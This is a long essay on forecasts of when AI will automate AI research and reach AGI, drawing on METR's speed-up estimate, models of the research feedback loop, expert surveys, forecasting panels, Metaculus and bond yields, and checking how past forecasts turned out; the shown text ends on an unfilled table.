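Lifland and colleagues took the findings of METR's report on Anthropic to mean that AI was making overall progress there 1.7 times as fast. This put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Staff would have to become more than 1.7 times as productive to speed up progress this much. If progress rose with the square root of labour, for instance, they would have to become 2.9 times as productive.

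Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. A result that unlikely should greatly reduce confidence in the model. Someone who was 90% sure of the model beforehand, and who thought this result ten times as likely if the model was wrong, should now be only 47% sure of it.

The measurement could also be wrong. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x means AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 to 2.1. A factor of 1.2 would not have been very surprising, because the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to Zvi.

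The group used several methods to turn the new evidence into a date for SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration |
| Extend staff estimates of their own productivity exponentially | mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate the benefit |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI does | late 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration |
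| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was helping a year earlier |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 | Assumes a software-only explosion |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 | Relies on a model that did not expect the speed-up |

Most of these dates are close together, but the methods overlap. Several use Anthropic's data, and the research taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

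The filtered model gives the earliest date for SAR, with a median of February 2027. The group ran the existing model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs that had a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026. In a typical one of those runs, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September, so SAR came soon afterwards.

Filtering works well if the model is right and only its inputs were uncertain. If the speed-up has a cause that the model leaves out, the remaining runs match the November figure for the wrong reason, and their date for SAR means little. The group also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May as well. This made the date later, because the speed-up had grown more slowly between May and November than in most of the runs that matched November alone.

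Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake in its inputs and structure, but reached no strong conclusions. One of their main candidates concerns coding by AI that is close to the automated coder. The mistake could also plausibly involve research taste. In August, Halstead had already noted early results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland and colleagues wanted to publish quickly and warned that their analysis might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

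Even without further acceleration, extending the recent trend in research taste also gives a date in the second half of 2027, so a median in that year does not depend on the filtered model alone. But this calculation depends on how good AI's research taste already is and how quickly it is improving, both of which are hard to measure.

### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Cunningham, who works at METR, and his co-authors, mostly university economists, published their analysis in September, before METR's report. They found that the feedback loop was probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

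return to research (r) × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of software efficiency > 1

One model sets r at 1 and measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In this model, each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

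To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. The researchers assumed that AI had made little difference in February 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers thought the staff had probably overestimated their gain, which would make the true figure even lower.

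The economists acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the inputs. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the gain per point may have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

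Their finding is compatible with METR's, because AI can make progress 1.7 times as fast while the loop is still too weak to keep progress accelerating without more chips, staff or other inputs. For the 2027 forecast to come true, AI must therefore provide a large speed-up today, and its contribution must keep growing quickly, either because the loop gets stronger or because companies keep adding resources.

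### Bottlenecks that could end an acceleration

AI progress can also accelerate only temporarily. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's computation to zero, training would still need half the original computation, so overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations because AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of training than others.

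The need for larger training runs could limit a software-only explosion more severely. Hans Gundlach and others found that algorithms have improved faster for the most advanced models (2.5x a year) than for small ones (1.5x a year). Some new methods help only when there is enough computation. If many future discoveries are like this, AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips could invent better algorithms but lack the computation to use them. Estimates of r based on past data could then be too high for a software-only explosion, because computing power was growing throughout that period.

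Companies can buy more chips if better AI earns them more money. This creates a larger feedback loop through the economy, which weakens the objection about fixed computing power. But this loop is slower because companies have to build data centres and power plants, which local opposition can block. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

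METR tentatively found that no such bottleneck was in sight at Anthropic, but this is hard to check because, according to Zvi, the company removed the analysis of several bottlenecks from the public report. The absence of a bottleneck is one of the assumptions that matter most for the 2027 dates. METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, on which the 1.7x figure depends, has the same problem.

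### Responses to the November forecast

The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind about their implications. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suggests that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* computation, which does not include experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so the effect could be large. If extra experiments and other inputs would have made progress 1.5 times as fast without AI, AI's own contribution would be only 1.33x.

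Tadepalli also objects to the step from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats this step as more AI research, so faster AI research brings TED-AI sooner. People who expect the step to take much longer usually argue that AI will need data from other fields, which better algorithms cannot provide. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. This is a good objection to the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, but it does not affect the forecast for SAR.

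Cunningham and colleagues likewise think acceleration is more likely to begin in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. They allow that AI might then discover a way to learn efficiently in other fields. Progress would then broaden, and the delay between SAR and TED-AI could still be short.

Zvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but if there is no slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it arrived by the end of 2028. He thinks many people should have switched to earlier dates months ago, and that some now expect superintelligence in 2027, which he considers a real possibility but not the expected outcome. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon.

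Naam's data on real work are the hardest to reconcile with the earliest forecasts. In October 2026, OpenAI's systems were about 13 doublings short of an 80% horizon of a working year. If a SAR needs that horizon, the systems' horizon would have to double roughly every nine days to reach it by February 2027, or about every month to reach it by the end of 2027. A SAR might not need such a long horizon, particularly if it can divide large projects into small tasks and check its own work. But it would need to be far more reliable on ordinary research tasks than OpenAI's systems were in October.

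## Surveys, forecasting panels and markets

The 2027 dates come from a small number of forecasters. Other researchers have put similar questions to thousands of AI specialists, a standing panel of experts, and users of a public forecasting website. Most of the answers are later than 2027. Economists have also checked bond prices for signs that investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

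AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016, which makes the surveys fairly easy to compare. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two conferences, and later ones covered five conferences and a journal. The table shows when the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of all occupations |
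|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put full automation 122 years after the 2016 survey, and adding 122 years to 2016 gives the 2138 date. Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2022 survey.

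The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Over the same period, the date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier but remained in the next century.

Portfolio points out that the forecast time left until HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 between the 2016 and 2024 surveys. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 come from an earlier forecast date. Each survey draws a new sample, so the earlier date doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their minds.

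In 2019, another team surveyed 296 researchers, including some who had answered in 2016 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Among those who answered both surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance. Yet the 2019 respondents as a whole expected many individual milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. For example, they gave AI even odds of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. Researchers can evidently come to expect AI to master particular tasks much sooner without expecting HLMI any sooner.

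### Who answers

Nine out of ten people who received an invitation in 2024 did not reply. AI Impacts also had to drop almost a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the method, but accepts that the group may have contributed by describing it too briefly. A low response rate biases the result if people with unusual views about the future of AI are more likely to reply, which is hard to check from the replies alone.

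According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in its sample, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. These researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have reasons to be enthusiastic about their employers' products, so including more of them would not necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

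The answers were also 21 months old when they were published. Researchers gave the 2042 date before METR published its first estimate of how quickly time horizons were growing, and almost two years before METR's study of Anthropic. The answers may accurately record what researchers thought in December 2024, but they cannot show whether researchers now find the 2027 forecasts convincing.

Groups with a special interest in the subject give earlier dates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered a questionnaire before a summit on existential risk, and their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. They follow the evidence closely, but many chose their careers because they expected powerful AI fairly soon.

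### Combining thousands of answers

Adamczewski explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers before they can combine them. The choice of curve matters most for people who think HLMI is far away. Suppose a respondent gives it a 20% chance within 20 years and a 30% chance within 40. The analyst has to extrapolate to find the median, the point at which the chance reaches 50%. Two standard statistical curves, the Weibull and the log-logistic, fit both answers exactly, so the answers give no reason to prefer either. The Weibull reaches 50% after 107 years and the log-logistic after 119.

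AI Impacts then averages the curves. For each year, it takes the mean of the probabilities that all the individual curves give. This differs from taking the median of people's median dates. To see how, suppose that there are three respondents with medians of 10, 25 and 150 years, and that each one's probability of arrival within t years is:

P(t) = t² / (t² + m²)

where m is that person's median. The table shows when each curve, and the average of the three, reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

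| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest respondent | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| Middle respondent | 8 years | 25 years | 75 years |
| Latest respondent | 50 years | 150 years | 450 years |
| Average of the three curves | 6 years | 29 years | 237 years |

The averaged curve has a median close to the middle respondent's, but its 10% date depends almost entirely on the earliest respondent and its 90% date on the latest. It combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between them, so it is much wider than the middle respondent's own curve. The width of the published curve therefore overstates how uncertain a typical researcher is.

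Survey respondents disagree widely about timing. In 2016, researchers from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those from North America in 74, although they had all read the same definition. Nobody has a good explanation for the 44-year gap between the regions.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years in which the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks others for the chance that HLMI will exist by certain dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. The two sets of answers should describe the same curve, but people asked for probabilities give later forecasts than people asked for years. AI Impacts found this in 2016 for HLMI and for most of the narrower milestones.

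The wording of the question may influence both groups' answers. Respondents asked for the year in which HLMI becomes as likely as not may assume that there is such a year and pick one within a familiar span of time. Those asked for a probability ten years from now can easily answer 5% or 10% without committing to much. These low near-term answers then pull the fitted curve towards later dates, even if the respondent has no firm view about what happens afterwards.

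AI Impacts asked some respondents for years and others for probabilities, and its combined forecast of 2042 includes both groups. The date would probably have been several years earlier if everyone had been asked for years, and several years later if everyone had been asked for probabilities. The survey is still worth considering, but a five-year change between surveys, such as the one from 2047 to 2042, is meaningful only because the mix of questions stayed the same.

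### Tasks, occupations and the slow tail

The gap between the dates forecast for tasks and for occupations is far larger. In 2016, most respondents received the question about HLMI and a smaller group the one about full automation of labour. The two dates therefore come from different people in the same population, and nobody had to give two visibly contradictory answers.

Questions asked earlier in the survey may explain some of the gap. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, people who get the question about all occupations must first forecast when machines will take over several specific ones. That probably makes them think about what is hard to automate in real jobs, such as a surgeon's. The HLMI question has no such lead-in, and only it tells people to assume that science continues without serious disruption.

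The shape of the curves magnifies the difference. In the 2023 survey, the chance of HLMI rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two percentage points a year. The chance that machines could do every occupation rose from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. On such a flat curve, a small change in probability moves the median by many years. If respondents had given probabilities ten points higher throughout, the median would have been about 20 years earlier.

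This does not explain the gap away. A straight line between the published points puts the chance of full automation by 2047 at about 15%, compared with 50% for HLMI. The true figure for full automation is probably a little higher, since such curves usually rise faster at the start. But if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the chance of full automation should be at least 50%. A difference of about 30 points is too big to be noise in a sample of this size.

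The survey can't settle which question is better. People who expect AI soon can argue that the HLMI question is cleaner because it does not make respondents think about particular jobs, and sceptics can reply that thinking about particular jobs makes a forecast realistic. The more cautious conclusion is that many researchers have no settled view about when AI could replace people, and work out an answer when asked.

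### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly to try to get more considered answers. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. They answer new questions roughly every month and explain their reasoning in writing.

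The experts disagreed widely in the first three rounds of questions, but their professions did not predict their views. The institute found no pattern of economists being sceptical about AI and industry staff being enthusiastic. It compared the groups of experts with each other in 408 ways, and 32 of the differences were statistically significant, not many more than the 20 or so one would expect by chance.

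The AGI dates come from the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. As described earlier, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. In the 2022 tournament that supplied estimates for Cotra's model, superforecasters also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. They gave roughly a 21% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The 2026 answers imply about 40% by 2047, so superforecasters have become much more confident that AGI will come by the middle of the century, but hardly more confident that it will come this century at all. (The two questions use different tests for AGI, which may account for part of the change.)

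The panel also forecast how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale on which electricity is a technology of the century and agriculture a technology of the millennium. On average, Forecasting Research Institute experts gave a 24% chance that AI will rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it will be even more important, comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of an effect at least roughly as large as the industrial revolution's. Yet their AGI dates imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median, but it also suggests that some experts expect AI to transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

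The panel had answered the same question about AI's importance nine months earlier, so the institute could compare each person's answers. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose by 0.2 steps on the ten-step scale for experts and by 0.39 for superforecasters. About three quarters stayed within one step of their earlier answer. These changes are small, given that some of the forecasters discussed above moved their dates by years during the same period.

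### Whether the panel's answers fit together

The panel also forecast METR's time horizons, which helps to check the assumptions behind its longer forecasts. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. If that means the middle of the year, the increase from 3.4 to eight hours would take three and a half years, or almost three years per doubling.

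| | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Date for 8 hours | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | about 7 months | about 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | about 7 months | about 15 months |

A forecaster could defend a slowdown. Perhaps computing power will become scarce, or METR will stop updating the test. But neither is likely to make progress nearly five times slower as soon as the year ends. A simpler explanation is that people answered the short-range question by extending the trend and the long-range one by intuition. (The medians for the two questions may also belong to different people, which would account for some of the difference.)

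If this is what happened, the AGI dates deserve less weight, since they are also long-range answers. At seven months per doubling, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 reaches eight hours in September 2027, not 2030. The panel could still be right about AGI if the hard part is something other than long software tasks, but its AGI date cannot count as a careful extrapolation of the measured trends.

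### Forecasting what the panel will say

Rewarding accurate forecasts of AGI requires a way to decide whether AGI has arrived. The institute lets the panel decide. It asks how likely it is that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then in what year.

An earlier question of this type caused a dispute. In its first round, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

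In November 2025, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. A politician who is likely to get 55% of the votes can have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, two panellists can both expect an average of 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" but disagree about the chance that a majority will. One who is certain that the share will be 23% sees no chance of a majority. Another, who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, puts the chance of a majority at 23%.

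The institute accepted the point and changed its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The change did not address the critics' further complaint that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and that respondents had no option for less progress. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" covers such worlds, because the slow scenario would still be the nearest description. That is logically sound, but the labels may have led panellists to overestimate how much progress counts as slow.

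The AGI question avoids the main mistake because it asks directly for the probability that a majority will agree. The 80% is therefore a probability, but of the panel's agreement, which could come years after the system itself if panellists wait for clear evidence or disagree about the definition. The institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so for most of the century the question concerns a vote that may never take place.

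Researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 22.3% said AGI was already here, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The poll's definition, which was easier to meet than the institute's, required AI to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person.

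The poll is too small to give a reliable date, and its answers are hard to reconcile. About 66% of the researchers said AGI existed or would arrive within five years, but 52.4% said it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have said both. They may expect a breakthrough soon, or they may have understood AGI differently in each question.

The institute's definition also requires AGI to be commercially available, so a system that a company kept for its own research would not count, even if it had started an intelligence explosion. Governments could also keep a system off the market. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth round, held in May and June. The median expert in that round gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The round dealt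 with risks and produced no new date for AGI.

### Metaculus

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can predict the date of an event and revise the prediction at any time. The site combines the predictions into a community forecast, giving more weight to recent ones. The forecast can therefore change within days of news, whereas the latest survey of AI researchers took almost two years to appear.

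Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one asks about "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system must do all of the following:

- pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a human
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences that require common sense to interpret
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
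- learn to explore the whole first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game, from less than 100 hours of play

The harder question is about the first general AI system, which must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can use text, images and sound and try to expose it as an AI. It must also answer expert-level questions in many subjects, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from the instructions.

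When the harder question opened in 2020, forecasters expected the system in about 50 years. By the end of 2024 the median forecast was around 2031. In late July 2026, with about 1,900 forecasters, it was October 2032, while the median for the easier question was August 2028. Almost all of the movement towards earlier dates happened before 2025. Since then the median for the harder question has moved slightly later, even as AI systems have improved quickly.

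The robot requirement is probably one reason for the later date. An AI could do the work of every researcher at an AI company without being able to build a model car, so a forecaster can, without contradiction, expect an automated researcher in 2027 and this question to remain unresolved into the 2030s. Metaculus forecasters also expect household robots like those in the institute's slow scenario to arrive in mid-2032, close to their date for general AI.

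The tests are also a problem in the easier question. AI systems have been able to do university entrance mathematics for years, but the question requires a single system to meet every condition, and someone has to run the tests. Its Turing test is based on the Loebner Prize, a contest that is no longer held. The 2028 date may therefore partly reflect when forecasters expect someone to run the tests.

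Metaculus forecasters choose to take part and risk only their reputations. They can also see the community forecast, so the opinions of the 1,900 forecasters are not fully independent. But their question has fixed conditions, and they can update their forecasts when those conditions start to look easier or harder to meet. The survey respondents had only a few minutes to answer and had to decide for themselves what "every task" meant.

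### What interest rates imply

Investors have a stronger incentive to forecast accurately because they lose money when they are wrong. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish therefore used real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to test whether markets expect transformative AI. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what is publicly known.

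People lend money because they would like to have more later. If they expect to be far richer in twenty years anyway, extra money then is worth less to them, and they will lend only at a high rate. If they expect to be dead, repayment is worth nothing, and they again require a high rate. Rapid growth and extinction should therefore both push long-term rates up. Economists summarise this in a formula:

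r ≈ ρ + h + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 0.5%, h is zero, θ is 1 and consumption grows by 1.5% a year, the interest rate is 2%. If growth rises to 30%, the interest rate becomes 30.5%. If growth stays at 1.5% but the chance of extinction is 10% a year, the interest rate is 12%.

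Share prices would be harder to interpret than interest rates, which move in the same direction for either outcome. Explosive growth would increase companies' profits, but it would also raise interest rates, making those future profits worth less today. The largest profits might also go to companies that do not exist yet or have not sold shares to the public.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher long-term real interest rates, as the theory requires. But when they wrote, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded only about 1.5% a year. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within those 30 years, whether it turned out well or badly.

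### How much probability a low rate rules out

A low real interest rate is good evidence against a confident forecast, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. Suppose the real rate is normally 2%, and investors see some chance of a breakthrough exactly 20 years from now. If it comes, either growth jumps to 30% or everyone dies. The table shows the yield a 30-year bond would have to offer, calculated with the formula above.

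| Chance of the breakthrough | 30-year rate if growth explodes | 30-year rate if humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| 80% | 6.7% | 7.4% |

The two columns are almost the same because after ten years of 30% growth, a bond's repayment is worth almost nothing to its owner. We therefore cannot infer from the bond market which outcome investors expect. For the same reason, a breakthrough with probability p during the life of a T-year bond can raise the rate by at most about −ln(1 − p)/T, which is 0.74 percentage points for a 20% chance over 30 years.

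Real rates often move by that much for other reasons, such as government borrowing, an ageing population or central bank policy. By 2025, American 30-year real rates were about a percentage point higher than when Chow and his co-authors wrote. In this example, a rise of that size could mean that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from zero to about one in four, but it could also have nothing to do with AI.

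Comparing bonds of different lengths could help show when investors expect AGI. In the example, a ten-year bond still pays 2% because it is repaid before the breakthrough could happen. If investors expected AGI in 2050, only the longest rates would reflect it, but if they expected it in 2027, rates on much shorter bonds would rise too. With a 50% chance, the rise would be hard to miss, at up to nearly seven percentage points on a ten-year bond.

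### Bond yields when new models appear

Another approach is to look at how interest rates change when investors get news about AI. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi did this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), using 15 major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates moved noticeably around the releases, but on average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks.

Using a formula like the one above, Andrews and Farboodi interpret the fall as a sign that investors had lowered their expectations of growth, or their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad. One would expect a rise if each new model had convinced investors that an explosion was closer.

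However, a model release changes prices only to the extent that it surprises investors. If they had expected more from a model than it delivered, rates could fall even though investors still thought transformative AI quite likely. The study therefore measures changes in belief, not its level. Fifteen events is also a small sample, and over several weeks bond prices respond to much news unrelated to AI.

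### Whether investors would know, and whether they could trade on it

By Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument, people who expect AGI soon can either accept that the market is probably right or conclude that it is wrong and try to profit from the error. Many of them think the market is wrong because few investors have looked closely at the evidence. Market prices can be slow to reflect unfamiliar technical information. In early 2020, for example, share prices stayed high for weeks after epidemiologists had begun to warn about a pandemic.

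This reply was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now. Investors have since put enormous sums into AI companies and data centres, which gives them strong reasons to study what AI will be able to do. Still, an investor can expect AI to be very profitable without considering 30% economic growth or extinction.

Profiting from the mistake is also difficult. An investor who expects rates to rise can borrow long-term bonds, sell them and buy them back later at a lower price. If the 30-year rate rises by one percentage point, a 30-year bond that pays only at maturity loses about 26% of its value. But the investor profits only once other people change their minds. If that takes ten years, the position costs money throughout, and a fund manager whose clients expect results every year may not be able to hold it.

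The problem is worse for bets on extinction, because no one can collect afterwards. The investor has to sell while others are becoming afraid and before the catastrophe happens. If AI progress is so fast that most people recognise the danger only in the last few months, the investor has little time to make money and may have little time to enjoy it. Bets on explosive growth have a milder version of this problem, because they pay out when everyone is already rich.

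Ordinary savers could also push up real interest rates without betting in financial markets, if enough of them saved less for retirement and borrowed more at today's rates. Someone who expects either great wealth or death within ten years has good reason to do both. But people with these beliefs own a small share of the world's savings, and many of them still pay into their pensions in case they are wrong.

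## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet check whether a forecast of AGI in 2050 was accurate. But many of the people who make such forecasts have also made predictions about the next few years, such as how AI will score on a test or how much AI companies will earn, and some of those outcomes are now known. They are only indirect evidence about the long-range forecasts, because someone can be right about next year's tests and wrong about 2050, or the reverse.

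### A tournament from before ChatGPT

The 2022 tournament that supplied superforecasters' estimates for Cotra's model had 169 participants, including experts on AI, climate change and nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

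| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than simply extending the current trend.

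In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky gave 16%. Christiano suggested that a gold should give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of his own (16/8, the ratio of their probabilities), and that no gold should give his own views 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's (92/84). He added that it would be reasonable to change very little, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

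By the same method, the four results in the table favour the experts over the superforecasters by 65 to 1 if they are treated as independent. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If they are treated as a single surprise, using each group's average probability (24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters), the ratio falls to about 2.5 to 1.

The gold medal also revealed less about AI than its fame suggests. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that models released before the 2025 contest already did fairly well on its problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve one medium-difficulty problem when given four attempts.

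### Coding, long tasks and mathematics

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made its forecasts much later but also underestimated progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives an even higher score, 53% by the end of 2025. However, a reader of the institute's post noted that GPT-5.2's 33% score comes from a set of 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the experts' forecast for 2026 amounts to about two, so the forecast seems to be off by years because of a difference of three problems.

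The panel expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach roughly 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and the public expected 3 hours. Within weeks, AI also came close to the panel's forecast and passed the public's. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought this was on track. The question may never get a clear answer because METR's measurements become unreliable for longer tasks.

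Todd underestimated how quickly AI would improve on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. After joining the panel in August 2025, he forecast scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most panellists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The largest error may be in forecasts of when AI will solve long-standing problems. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The previous survey's answer was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Researchers had moved this date later while moving their date for HLMI earlier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier forecast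 from the institute's experts, whose median was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* treats the problem as solved, but Todd says formal validation could take several years. The 2054 forecast looks badly wrong, but that won't be certain until the solution is validated.

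A less famous but better established result came in May 2026, when OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that human researchers adapted the technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. If the unit distance conjecture is the kind of long-standing problem the survey meant, the surveyed researchers' forecast was off by 28 years, though it is debatable whether the conjecture belongs in the same class as a Millennium Prize problem.

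Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. In mathematics, at least, high test scores turned out to be a good indicator of what AI could do outside the test.

### A more accurate survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 responded (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040, far earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with what happened.

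| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
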